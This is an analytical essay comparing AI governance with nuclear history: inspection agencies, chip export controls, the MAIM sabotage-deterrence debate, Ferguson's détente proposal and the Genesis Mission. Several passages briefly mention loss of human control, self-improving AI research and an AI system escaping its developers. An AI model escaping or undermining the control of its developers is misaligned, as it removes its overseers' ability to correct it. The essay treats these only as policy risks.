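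A two-day Global Dialogue on AI Governance was due to open in Geneva on 6 July, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). Later that month, Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican and urged world leaders to halt the arms races in AI and nuclear weapons, as Diaz-Maurin (2026) reports in *AI for peace*. They were partly worried about the use of AI in nuclear decisions, which is a separate matter from whether AI resembles nuclear technology.

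The analogy returned in September, when a diplomat running to succeed Guterres called for governments to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons and warned that a third world war would involve AI too, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) predicted that AI would dominate the coming week of talks between world leaders at the UN. AI was also among the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House that month, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Guterres wanted countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. That is much faster than the nuclear precedents, since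 the IAEA was established twelve years after the end of the Second World War and the NPT took longer still.

Six days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that nations must agree on one principle, that humans always retain control over AI systems. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The summit in Manchester will be held in November 2027, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026).

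The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four aims for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public learn of the risks.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
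- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement contains no nuclear comparison or mention of the IAEA or the bomb, and it doesn't cite the summer's break-ins as a warning. Burnham based his case on what the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies had told him about the approach of systems that could improve themselves without human direction. As a recent example of harm, he cited a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. He thought its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools.

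Parts of the compact still resemble the IAEA's work. Reporting by developers is a loose form of declaration, and checks by independent experts could grow into inspection. The Prime Minister's Office describes nothing like material accounting or referral. It also mentions no threshold above which an international body could restrict a system, which OpenAI's 2023 proposal included. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these might fill some of the gaps. The G20 reaches agreements by consensus, so either the United States or China, which are both members, could block a stricter compact.

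## Nuclear non-proliferation and deterrence as models for AI rivalry between states

An inspection agency of the kind OpenAI proposed would work for governments that had already agreed to limit AI. The United States and China have no such agreement, so some strategists look to nuclear history for policies that a state can start without an agreement. One is non-proliferation, which means preventing a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or groups, usually by controlling an ingredient they would need. Another is deterrence, which means discouraging a rival from doing something by threatening to punish it or to make the attempt fail.

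Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend both non-proliferation and deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is at the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They also expect rival states to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage.

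### Chips and enriched uranium

Natural uranium can't be used in a bomb. A state must first raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1% to around 90%, or make plutonium in a reactor. Both are difficult, so governments that control these materials have a good deal of influence over who gets a bomb.

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest an analogy between uranium and compute. They argue that compute is easier to govern than AI's other inputs, such as data, algorithms and skilled people, because officials can detect it, count it and deny it to particular users, and because a few companies dominate its supply.

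| Feature | Enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | Plants in a dozen or so countries | Mostly one Taiwanese company, using machines from one Dutch company |
| How an outsider might find it | Radiation, and particles that settle around enrichment plants | A single chip gives off no signal, but a large data centre is big, hot and hungry for electricity |
| How to measure it | Weight and degree of enrichment | Number of chips, their speed and how long they run |
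| Whether use consumes it | A reactor burns its fuel and needs more | Chips last for years but fall behind newer ones |
| Whether people can copy the product | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with a model's weights can copy the model almost for free |

Chips do better than uranium in the first row. The Taiwanese company is TSMC, which depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Horowitz and Kahn accept that this supply chain is very concentrated today, but think Chinese companies could eventually catch up.

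Measurement also works fairly well. Under an order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, American companies had to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and any cluster of chips that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at the second threshold, running at full speed, would take just under 12 days to reach the first. Real clusters run slower than their rated speed, so anyone who can count the chips can put an upper limit on how much training their owner could have done.

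The difference in the fourth row affects how much power a supplier keeps after a sale. A country that imports reactor fuel has to buy more every year or two, and the supplier can refuse, whereas imported chips remain usable until they wear out. Improvements in chips partly restore the supplier's power, since by Sastry and colleagues' figures the computing power that a dollar buys doubles roughly every two to two and a half years. The compute used for notable models grew much faster, doubling about every six months, because developers kept buying more chips. A developer cut off from new chips could therefore fall behind quite quickly, even if it kept all the chips it had.

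The nuclear comparison fails most badly because a stolen or released model, unlike a bomb, can be copied many times. Running a model also takes much less compute than training it. So a state that controls chips can influence who trains the most capable models, but has much less influence over who uses them afterwards. Ferguson (2026) gives a recent example in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper. Anthropic's model Mythos was so good at finding weaknesses in software that it threatened most security systems. Anthropic estimated that open-source developers, foreign programmes and others outside anyone's control would match it within six to 18 months.

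Because of problems like these, Sastry and colleagues think controls on compute may determine when people get a capability, who gets it first and for what purpose, rather than whether it spreads. Society would have to use the extra time to prepare. Horowitz and Kahn similarly say that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up. The two sides disagree more about the uranium analogy than about what chip controls can do.

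Nuclear controls didn't depend on scarcity alone either. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that in 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, expected that eight more states might have nuclear weapons within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He also expected that the cost might then fall to between a half and a fifth of what it had been. China, Israel and India went on to get nuclear weapons, and South Africa built a few and dismantled them. The other four had the industry to try. Japan today enriches uranium and owns tonnes of separated plutonium, but has no nuclear weapons.

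Countries that decided against the bomb did so for reasons that included American protection, the NPT and opposition at home. Control of materials helped by making the bomb slower and more expensive to build, but many governments also concluded that they didn't need one. It is hard to imagine a government concluding that it doesn't need AI, so chip controls can't be expected to work as well as uranium controls did.

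### What the nuclear bargain offered in return

Under the NPT, most states agreed to give up the bomb and accept inspectors in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe tries to copy this bargain in the 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace". Hatz describes it as modelled on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and restricting the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries that stay out.

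Such a club would give governments a reason to join, which an export ban alone doesn't. But Atoms for Peace also showed the risk of sharing technology. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, with heavy water from the United States. The members of a chip club could try to avoid this by keeping the chips at home and selling revocable online access to models. Countries that joined would then depend permanently on the members that owned the chips. Hatz notes that critics already accuse such clubs, like the nuclear system before them, of dividing the world into ranks.

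The club would also need to check that its members were keeping their promises. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined how well verification worked for treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and nuclear test bans. The strongest verification system for each kind of treaty has no known major failure, although earlier and weaker systems did fail, as in Iraq.

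For AI, Baker considers rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips, with mechanisms built into the chips to show how they had been used. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said they were and that nobody had tampered with the mechanisms. Baker roughly calculates that this would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections. Secrecy would be a serious obstacle, but nearly every state has told inspectors where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons.

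This is encouraging, but it depends on engineers developing ways to check a chip's computations without exposing its owner's data, and on governments building a limited system before they urgently need a complete one. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors covered only research reactors at first and nuclear facilities in general later, and the superpowers let inspectors count their intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. States that begin only when they are frightened will have no weaker system to build on.

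### Selling chips to China

American policy towards China has adopted this model's restrictions but not its bargain. In October 2022 the US government barred companies from selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and put strict controls on the equipment and software for making them. It updated the rules a year later. According to Sastry and colleagues, chip makers were among the strongest critics, and China responded by restricting exports of raw materials that chip makers need. Some commentators thought the United States had acted too early and would have kept more influence by letting China continue to depend on Western suppliers. When Huawei sold a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip in 2023, they cited it as evidence that the controls were speeding up China's efforts to become self-sufficient. Others replied that China had been working towards independence long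 before 2022.

Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of chips made by the American company Nvidia, but the controls have had some effect. Ferguson wrote in June 2026 that China still couldn't buy ASML's most advanced machines, and so couldn't make advanced chips cheaply and in large numbers.

In a statement that May, quoted by Ferguson, Anthropic called the export controls "incredibly successful". It wanted the government to strengthen them and lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities. With stronger restrictions, it said, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Neither Anthropic nor the chip makers are neutral on this policy, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and chip makers lose sales when the government restricts exports.

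CoCom is a closer precedent for the chip controls than the NPT. Through this committee, the United States and its allies withheld militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc for most of the Cold War, whereas the NPT was a joint project of the United States and the Soviet Union. An argument for a lead over one rival is therefore not really an argument for non-proliferation, and comparing chips with uranium makes the controls seem to serve the common interest more than they do. Such a policy may be wise, but it gives the targeted country no reason to cooperate and a strong reason to build its own industry.

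### From mutual destruction to mutual sabotage

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had so many nuclear weapons, some of them hidden in submarines, that enough would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. Neither could gain by striking first, a situation strategists called mutual assured destruction (MAD). MAD requires each side to have weapons that can survive an attack and a population that remains vulnerable to one. In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit their missile defences, which helped keep both populations vulnerable.

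In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make mutual assured destruction (MAD) effective. Both sides know which act would bring retaliation, namely a nuclear attack. They can detect one and identify who launched it. Their own weapons would survive it and reach the enemy. The weapons don't escape their owners' control. And each side understands that all of this is true of the other.

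Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) takes its name from mutual assured destruction, but it relies on the threat of sabotaging a rival's AI project rather than on nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless. Rivals would see such a project as a threat to their survival and would disable it before it was finished. They could start with covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Because every government can foresee this, none should expect to complete a bid for dominance.

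Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as pre-emption rather than retaliation, since the threatened attack comes before the rival has attacked anyone. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say the parallel with mutual assured destruction (MAD) was meant as a teaching aid, and that the case for MAIM rests on the features of AI itself.

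The history of pre-emption is much less reassuring than that of MAD. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued the bomb in a secret programme that inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War. American and Israeli aircraft struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the two countries were at war with Iran again in 2026. By September 2026 the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors. The attacks may well have delayed both programmes, but they also gave both governments a reason to hide what remained. This matters for MAIM because a state has to be able to see a project to threaten it.

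### When a threat of sabotage deters

A simple example shows how likely sabotage must seem for the threat of it to deter a country. Country A leads in AI and is deciding whether to start building superintelligence. On an arbitrary scale, holding back is worth 0 to A, success is worth 100, and starting the project only to lose it to sabotage is worth −40. If A thinks country B will stop the project with probability *q*, then starting it is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 40*q* on average. This is negative, and A holds back, only if *q* is above about 0.71.

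To stop the project, B has to notice it in time, decide to act, and carry out an attack that works. If B has a 90% chance of success at each step, its chance of stopping the project, *q*, is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is just enough to deter A. If the chance at each step drops only to 80%, *q* falls to 0.51 and A does better by racing.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state is about as badly off giving up a project as having it sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. If so, the loss of 40 in the example becomes 0, and A should race unless it is certain that B will stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state which raced regardless would face increasingly severe attacks. It would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research. If they are right, the loss is greater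 than 0, but whether it reaches 40 depends on how far B is willing to escalate, which A can only guess.

B has seen signs that A is close to superintelligence and thinks there is a 50% chance that the signs are right. An attack today would succeed, but B would lose 30 to retaliation whether or not the signs were right. If B waits and the signs were wrong, it loses nothing. If they were right, B can attack later, once it is sure. B also loses 30 if a late attack succeeds, but if it fails, A dominates B and B loses 100.

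When a late attack has a 90% chance of success, B's average loss from waiting is 18.5, so B waits. If A has begun moving its computers underground, a late attack has only a 20% chance of success. B's average loss from waiting is then 43, and B does better by attacking now, even though there is a 50% chance that A's project is harmless. A can make the same calculation and may decide to attack first.

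The threat is therefore stable only while each side is confident that it could still stop the other later. *Against racing to AGI*, a July 2025 paper, similarly warns that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

Hiding nuclear missiles in submarines made both sides safer because it made a surprise attack pointless, whereas hiding an AI project makes a surprise attack more tempting. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But under the same strategy, developers are supposed to protect their model weights from theft by terrorists. A laboratory might manage to keep thieves out while leaving its power supply exposed to a foreign air force, but this would be an odd thing to ask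 of a company, and few voters would like it.

### Seeing, drawing the line and stopping

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals could observe each other's AI progress well enough to deter each other. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, he argues that spies would watch chips, compute and data centres, which are poor guides to progress. American officials might attack because they saw China stockpiling chips, when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. They might also miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less than the leading American models, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

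Espionage creates its own problems, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal it. Arnold also expects each side to put out false information about its progress. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They're right that governments will spy and worry whether or not anyone calls the situation MAIM, but that doesn't show that MAIM reduces the danger. Whether it does depends on the talks and verification that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend alongside the threats.

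Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI research runs entirely without people rather than with AI assisting them. They argue that deterrence can also work without an exact line. American generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

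The power grid is a fair example, but everyone would notice a blackout. A company that hands over its research to AI will probably do so task by task, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether its staff still make the important decisions or just approve the AI's suggestions. This problem was fairly abstract in 2025, before the British government's warnings about self-improving systems. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if those projections are wrong.

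Sabotage also might not work. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. They also doubt that a government would dare to attack. Under the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, so China might choose to risk domination instead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars, give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground, and depend on supply chains that a major power could block for months or years.

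That reply is convincing about the data centres of 2025. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies the underlying assumption that, at some level of progress, states can both observe a project and stop it, and that stopping it there prevents AI that is smarter than people. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not oppose the use of force. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for a moratorium that governments would be willing to enforce by bombing rogue data centres. But if better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs, the data centre that states must find and stop gets smaller every year. MAIM looks more workable as a temporary arrangement, and Hendrycks and Khoja present it as a way to gain some years in which states could agree on verification.

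They also say it is unhelpful to judge MAIM by the standards of MAD. If MAIM is judged separately, some of Wildeford and Delaney's seven conditions no longer apply. A state that sabotages a project in advance doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and it may not matter if nobody knows who did it. Other conditions become stricter. A government has to act on a forecast under MAIM, whereas under MAD it could wait for missiles to appear on its radar.

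Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence against a rival that wants total power. Each description fits some cases, but the state making the threat decides which one applies.

Some of the same RAND researchers have since drawn a different lesson from the Cold War. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller don't propose to win the race or to slow it down.

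In the example, this means reducing the 100 that B loses if A gets there first. If B expects to lose only 40 in that case, its average loss from waiting is 19, even when a late attack has just a 20% chance of success, and B has no reason to strike early. This may be the idea from nuclear strategy that is closest to what kept the Cold War stable, because it makes a surprise matter less. It fails if superintelligence would overwhelm any defence, and it doesn't address an AI system that escapes its own developers.

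### Ferguson's case for détente

The historian Niall Ferguson wants the American and Chinese governments to negotiate now. He compares 2026 with the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, though he admits the analogy is imperfect. In his account, for at least six months the United States had models such as Mythos and China didn't. The Trump administration's declared strategy was "to achieve global AI dominance". President Xi Jinping might reasonably fear a crippling cyberattack and decide to act first.

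Ferguson thinks Xi would do so through Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might not need to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave the Americans to decide whether to fight about it. Concentrated production makes chips easy to control, but it also puts most of the supply on an island that one of the rivals claims as its own, which has no exact parallel in the history of uranium.

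He proposes arms control, with the United States and China using their joint lead to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons in the late 1960s. American companies would make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

Ferguson knows that the timing is awkward for an agreement with China. Soviet leaders didn't feel ready to limit strategic weapons until they had caught up, which took until the 1970s. He argues that China needs an agreement sooner because it is behind and exposed. But the Soviet Union was also behind and exposed in 1946, and it refused the Baruch Plan. The history he recounts suggests that China would rather catch up first. His partial answer is that the United States must restrain itself, as he believes President Truman did during the American nuclear monopoly. An American offer to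 limit the United States' own most advanced models might interest China, though American politicians who talk of winning would find it hard to make. An offer to freeze every country at its current level probably wouldn't interest China.

His proposal also has to work quickly. Negotiations on the NPT began in earnest in 1965, twenty years after the first bomb, and took three years. If Anthropic's estimate for Mythos was right, negotiators would have had at most 18 months to agree on a treaty covering models of that level before the models spread.

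### Whether AI's value comes all at once

Much of this depends on whether a lead in AI is like owning the bomb or, as Horowitz and Kahn hold, more like owning better aircraft. Chip controls, which follow the non-proliferation model, can be worthwhile if AI's value rises gradually, because even a temporary lead of a year is then worth something. MAIM, which follows the deterrence model, makes sense only if that value jumps suddenly, because no sensible government would bomb a data centre to stop a rival from becoming slightly more productive.

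The changes AI has brought so far look mostly continuous, and none resembles a monopoly on the atomic bomb. When Wildeford and Delaney wrote, China was about six months behind the United States, and neither dominated the other. Ferguson describes how the American military used AI to help hit more than 2,000 targets in Iran in four days, but then couldn't reopen the Strait of Hormuz at an acceptable cost. He also suspects that press reports exaggerated AI's part in the campaign.

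Measuring the gap in months can mislead, however. If the leader's capability doubles every year, a rival six months behind has about 70% of it. If AI takes over the research and capability doubles every month, that rival has less than 2%. Even if value rises smoothly with performance, the rival could then see the race as all or nothing. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" for this sort of reason. A Chinese official who read that alongside the company's request for a lead of 12 to 24 months might well see a bid for dominance, whatever Anthropic intended. By the logic of MAIM, that belief alone could be enough to prompt sabotage.

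## The Manhattan Project as a model for a national AI programme

A government that thinks a lead in AI could become permanent may not want to rely on private companies to win it. The Manhattan Project is a famous precedent for the US government taking charge. In 1942 the US Army took over atomic research that scattered university groups had begun, and three years later it had two working bomb designs. Since late 2024 a congressional commission, an energy secretary and a president have all called for something similar in AI, though their plans were rather different.

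### From a race to AGI to a science programme

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on how relations with China affect national security. In November 2024 its 12 members voted unanimously to submit the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Their first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for US defence orders, so suppliers would have to fill those orders before any others.

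In Khong's terms, the comparison defined the situation as a race and suggested a remedy. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the recommendation, also used it to predict the remedy's chances. In an interview with Axios (2025), he said that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had both worked through contracts with industry, so an AGI project could too. His moral argument was that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". He said this when asked whether humans could lose control of AGI, but it only explains who he thinks should own the technology. He did add that there were risks, and that people would have to confront them along the way.

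Garrison Lovely disputed the premise on the day the report came out. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he pointed out that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where the commissioners recommend racing to build it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but Lovely found no evidence for this in the report. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030 and an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which looks more like ordinary industrial policy than a race to build superintelligence. Lovely compares the Commission's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, though it turned out to have four.

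After the surprise of DeepSeek's R1, Kuiken told Axios that he had already urged his fellow commissioners to assume that China might surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to find out. This is a reasonable planning rule, but a government that follows it will race even without evidence of a rival. R1 also came from a private company, so it doesn't show that the Chinese state had its own Manhattan Project.

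Energy Secretary Chris Wright took up the comparison in February 2025 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the original project enriched uranium. According to Nashville public radio station WPLN, he said, "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," and that it was critical for the United States to win this race as it had won the first. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) gives the line in slightly different words.

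Wright used the analogy to describe the situation and what was at stake. His remedy was much vaguer than the Commission's and amounted to more nuclear power for AI and more use of AI by government scientists. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* describes him at a news conference with Greg Brockman of OpenAI, on a day when scientists from nine national laboratories were trying out companies' models. During the war, Oak Ridge was a closed town left off public maps, and most of its workers did not know what they were making.

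President Trump made the comparison official on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", and said the project had helped win the Second World War and lay the basis for the Department of Energy and its laboratories. He too described a race, for "global technology dominance" in AI. The comparison conveys how much is at stake but has little to do with the policy itself, since the order sets up a programme for using AI in science and doesn't mention AGI.

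### What Genesis consists of

The programme centres on the American Science and Security Platform, which the Department of Energy is to run. It would combine the department's supercomputers with commercial cloud computing and scientific data that federal agencies have collected over decades. Researchers would use these to train scientific foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks in a field such as chemistry. They would also build AI agents that propose hypotheses and run experiments, some in robotic laboratories. *The Genesis Mission*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the appeal with a laboratory robot that carried out 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student would run in four years.

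The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) sets the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research. CSIS says the government wants to achieve this in ten years. Trump set shorter deadlines for more modest steps. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. He had until 21 August 2026 to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one of them, if Congress provided the money. His first annual report to the president was due on 24 November.

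The department moved fairly quickly on the parts that cost little. It announced agreements with 24 organisations in December 2025, many of them technology companies, and published a list of 26 challenges in February 2026. CSIS expected the rest to be harder. AI specialists earn much more in industry than at a national laboratory, and budget cuts and departures had already strained the staff. Even the department's own laboratories keep their data on different networks. The order came with no new money, so the platform would have to take computers and funds from existing research, whose scientists would probably object.

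In the president's budget request for 2027, the Department of Energy asked for $7.14 billion for its Office of Science, the main federal funder of research in physics, and called Genesis a primary focus of that office. This was $1.1 billion less than in 2026, mostly because the request would have moved $1.2 billion to a new office for AI and quantum computing, according to the House Science Committee.

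The House's spending bill would instead give the Office of Science $8.53 billion and the new office nothing. FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, nevertheless said the bill included support for Genesis. That is possible because Office of Science laboratories could do the work without the new office. In the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*, the committee's total for energy and water agencies is about $62.5 billion, within $200 million of the president's, which suggests that the committee was not simply trying to save money.

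### The spending compared

Deborah Stine compared large federal research programmes for the Congressional Research Service in 2009 and found that annual spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at about 0.4% of American GDP. Apollo peaked at about the same share. American GDP is roughly $32 trillion in 2026, so a programme with the same share would now cost about $130 billion a year.

Genesis has no single budget line to compare with this, but it is clearly far smaller. The $1.2 billion that the president wanted to move to the new office is about a hundredth of $130 billion. Even if Genesis took over the entire Office of Science, it would be about an eighteenth of the size.

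In October 2026 Fortune reported that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of as much as $740 billion. Some of this pays for warehouses or for buildings in other countries, so dividing the total by American GDP overstates the share of the economy going to AI in the United States. But even half the total would be nearly three times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Tooze, 2026) quotes a longer-range estimate by the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh that investment in data centres and related AI infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032.

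| Spending | Amount in one year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | Just under $1 billion in 1940s dollars | 0.4% |
| Proposed transfer to the AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | 0.004% |
| Office of Science, 2027 request | $7.14 billion | 0.02% |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | Up to $740 billion | 2.3% |
| AI infrastructure, average for 2025 to 2032 | About $1.3 trillion | 3.6% |

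The Manhattan Project depended on government money because no company in 1942 would have paid for an atomic bomb. Companies are already spending several times as much on AI, relative to the size of the economy, as the government spent on the bomb. If AI needs a national project, the reason must be something other than funding.

### What made the original work

The Manhattan Project had one customer, the US Army, which wanted a weapon as soon as possible and cared little about the price. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, could therefore pay for several methods of enriching uranium at once, and for plutonium production as well, without knowing which would work. AI companies have to please their investors and many customers who want different things. One department runs Genesis, but its users will include many agencies, universities and companies. CSIS doubts that anybody has worked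 out who will decide which projects get time on the platform.

The project also had a defined product. Groves needed a bomb that an aeroplane could carry, and physicists could estimate how much uranium or plutonium it would take. The Commission, by contrast, defined AGI in one sentence both as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains and as systems that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. Lovely points out that a system that only equalled people would meet the first part of that definition but not the second. An official would need to know which part applied before signing a contract.

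This also makes it hard to declare a national AI programme a success, and hard to end it. When the Army exploded a test device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, the people there could see that it had worked. No single test could establish that an AI system had surpassed the best human minds at everything. A doubling of scientific productivity is not much easier to recognise, because researchers still have to settle how to define and track research output, as CSIS notes.

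Even a country that clearly won the race to AGI would have to decide what to do next, as the pseudonymous writer Gwern points out in a comment that Lovely reprints. If the United States reached AGI a year before China, China would then know that it can be done, have some idea how, and have every reason to hurry. The United States could attack Chinese AI programmes, try to have them banned, sell China access, or enjoy a year of fast growth. Gwern doubts that those who want to race have chosen among these options. The Manhattan Project's planners had a use for the bomb as soon as it was ready, because the United States was already at war. The United States then had a nuclear monopoly for four years but, as the failure of the Baruch Plan showed, did not manage to turn it into lasting control.

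Kuiken is right that industry did much of the Manhattan Project's work, but the government owned the plants and what they produced. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, and the University of California ran the laboratory at Los Alamos. DuPont, which people had accused of profiteering in the First World War, took a fee of one dollar above its costs.

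The Commission's plan copies the contracts but does not specify that the government would own the AGI. Trump's order likewise leaves officials to write policies on who owns and licenses inventions made under Genesis. The partners that CSIS lists, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, keep their own models. These arrangements are closer to ordinary government procurement than to Hanford. They may well suit a science programme, but they would not give the government control of a superintelligence that a partner built with its own money.

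The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) draws different lessons from the Manhattan Project, that talent and steady research funding matter, and argues that China is applying them better than the United States. The emphasis on talent fits the history, because European refugees such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe were among the project's leading physicists. Genesis would also compare worst with the Manhattan Project on this reading, because it has a depleted laboratory staff and relies on borrowed money. But steady funding describes American science after 1945 better than it does the bomb project, which lasted only a few years and spent most of its money on factories.

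### Secrecy

Advocates of a state project rely most on the remaining feature, secrecy. Groves divided the work so that people knew only what their own jobs required. Congress voted most of the money without knowing what it was for. Vice-President Harry Truman learned the details only after President Roosevelt died in April 1945.

The Soviet Union knew much more about the project than Truman did. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence information about the plutonium bomb, and the device the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was largely a copy of it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, concludes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that even extraordinary wartime secrecy failed to prevent serious leaks.

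Secrecy did work in at least one case. In 1940 physicists in the United States agreed not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists wrongly ruled out graphite and spent the war trying to get enough heavy water instead. Hiding one result from people who did not know it existed was evidently easier than keeping spies out of an organisation that employed more than 100,000 people.

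Leaks like those from the Manhattan Project would matter more for an AI project. Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium, and historians usually estimate that espionage saved it only a year or two. A thief who copies a model's weights can skip nearly all the equivalent work. An AI project would therefore need far tighter secrecy than Los Alamos had to get the same protection.

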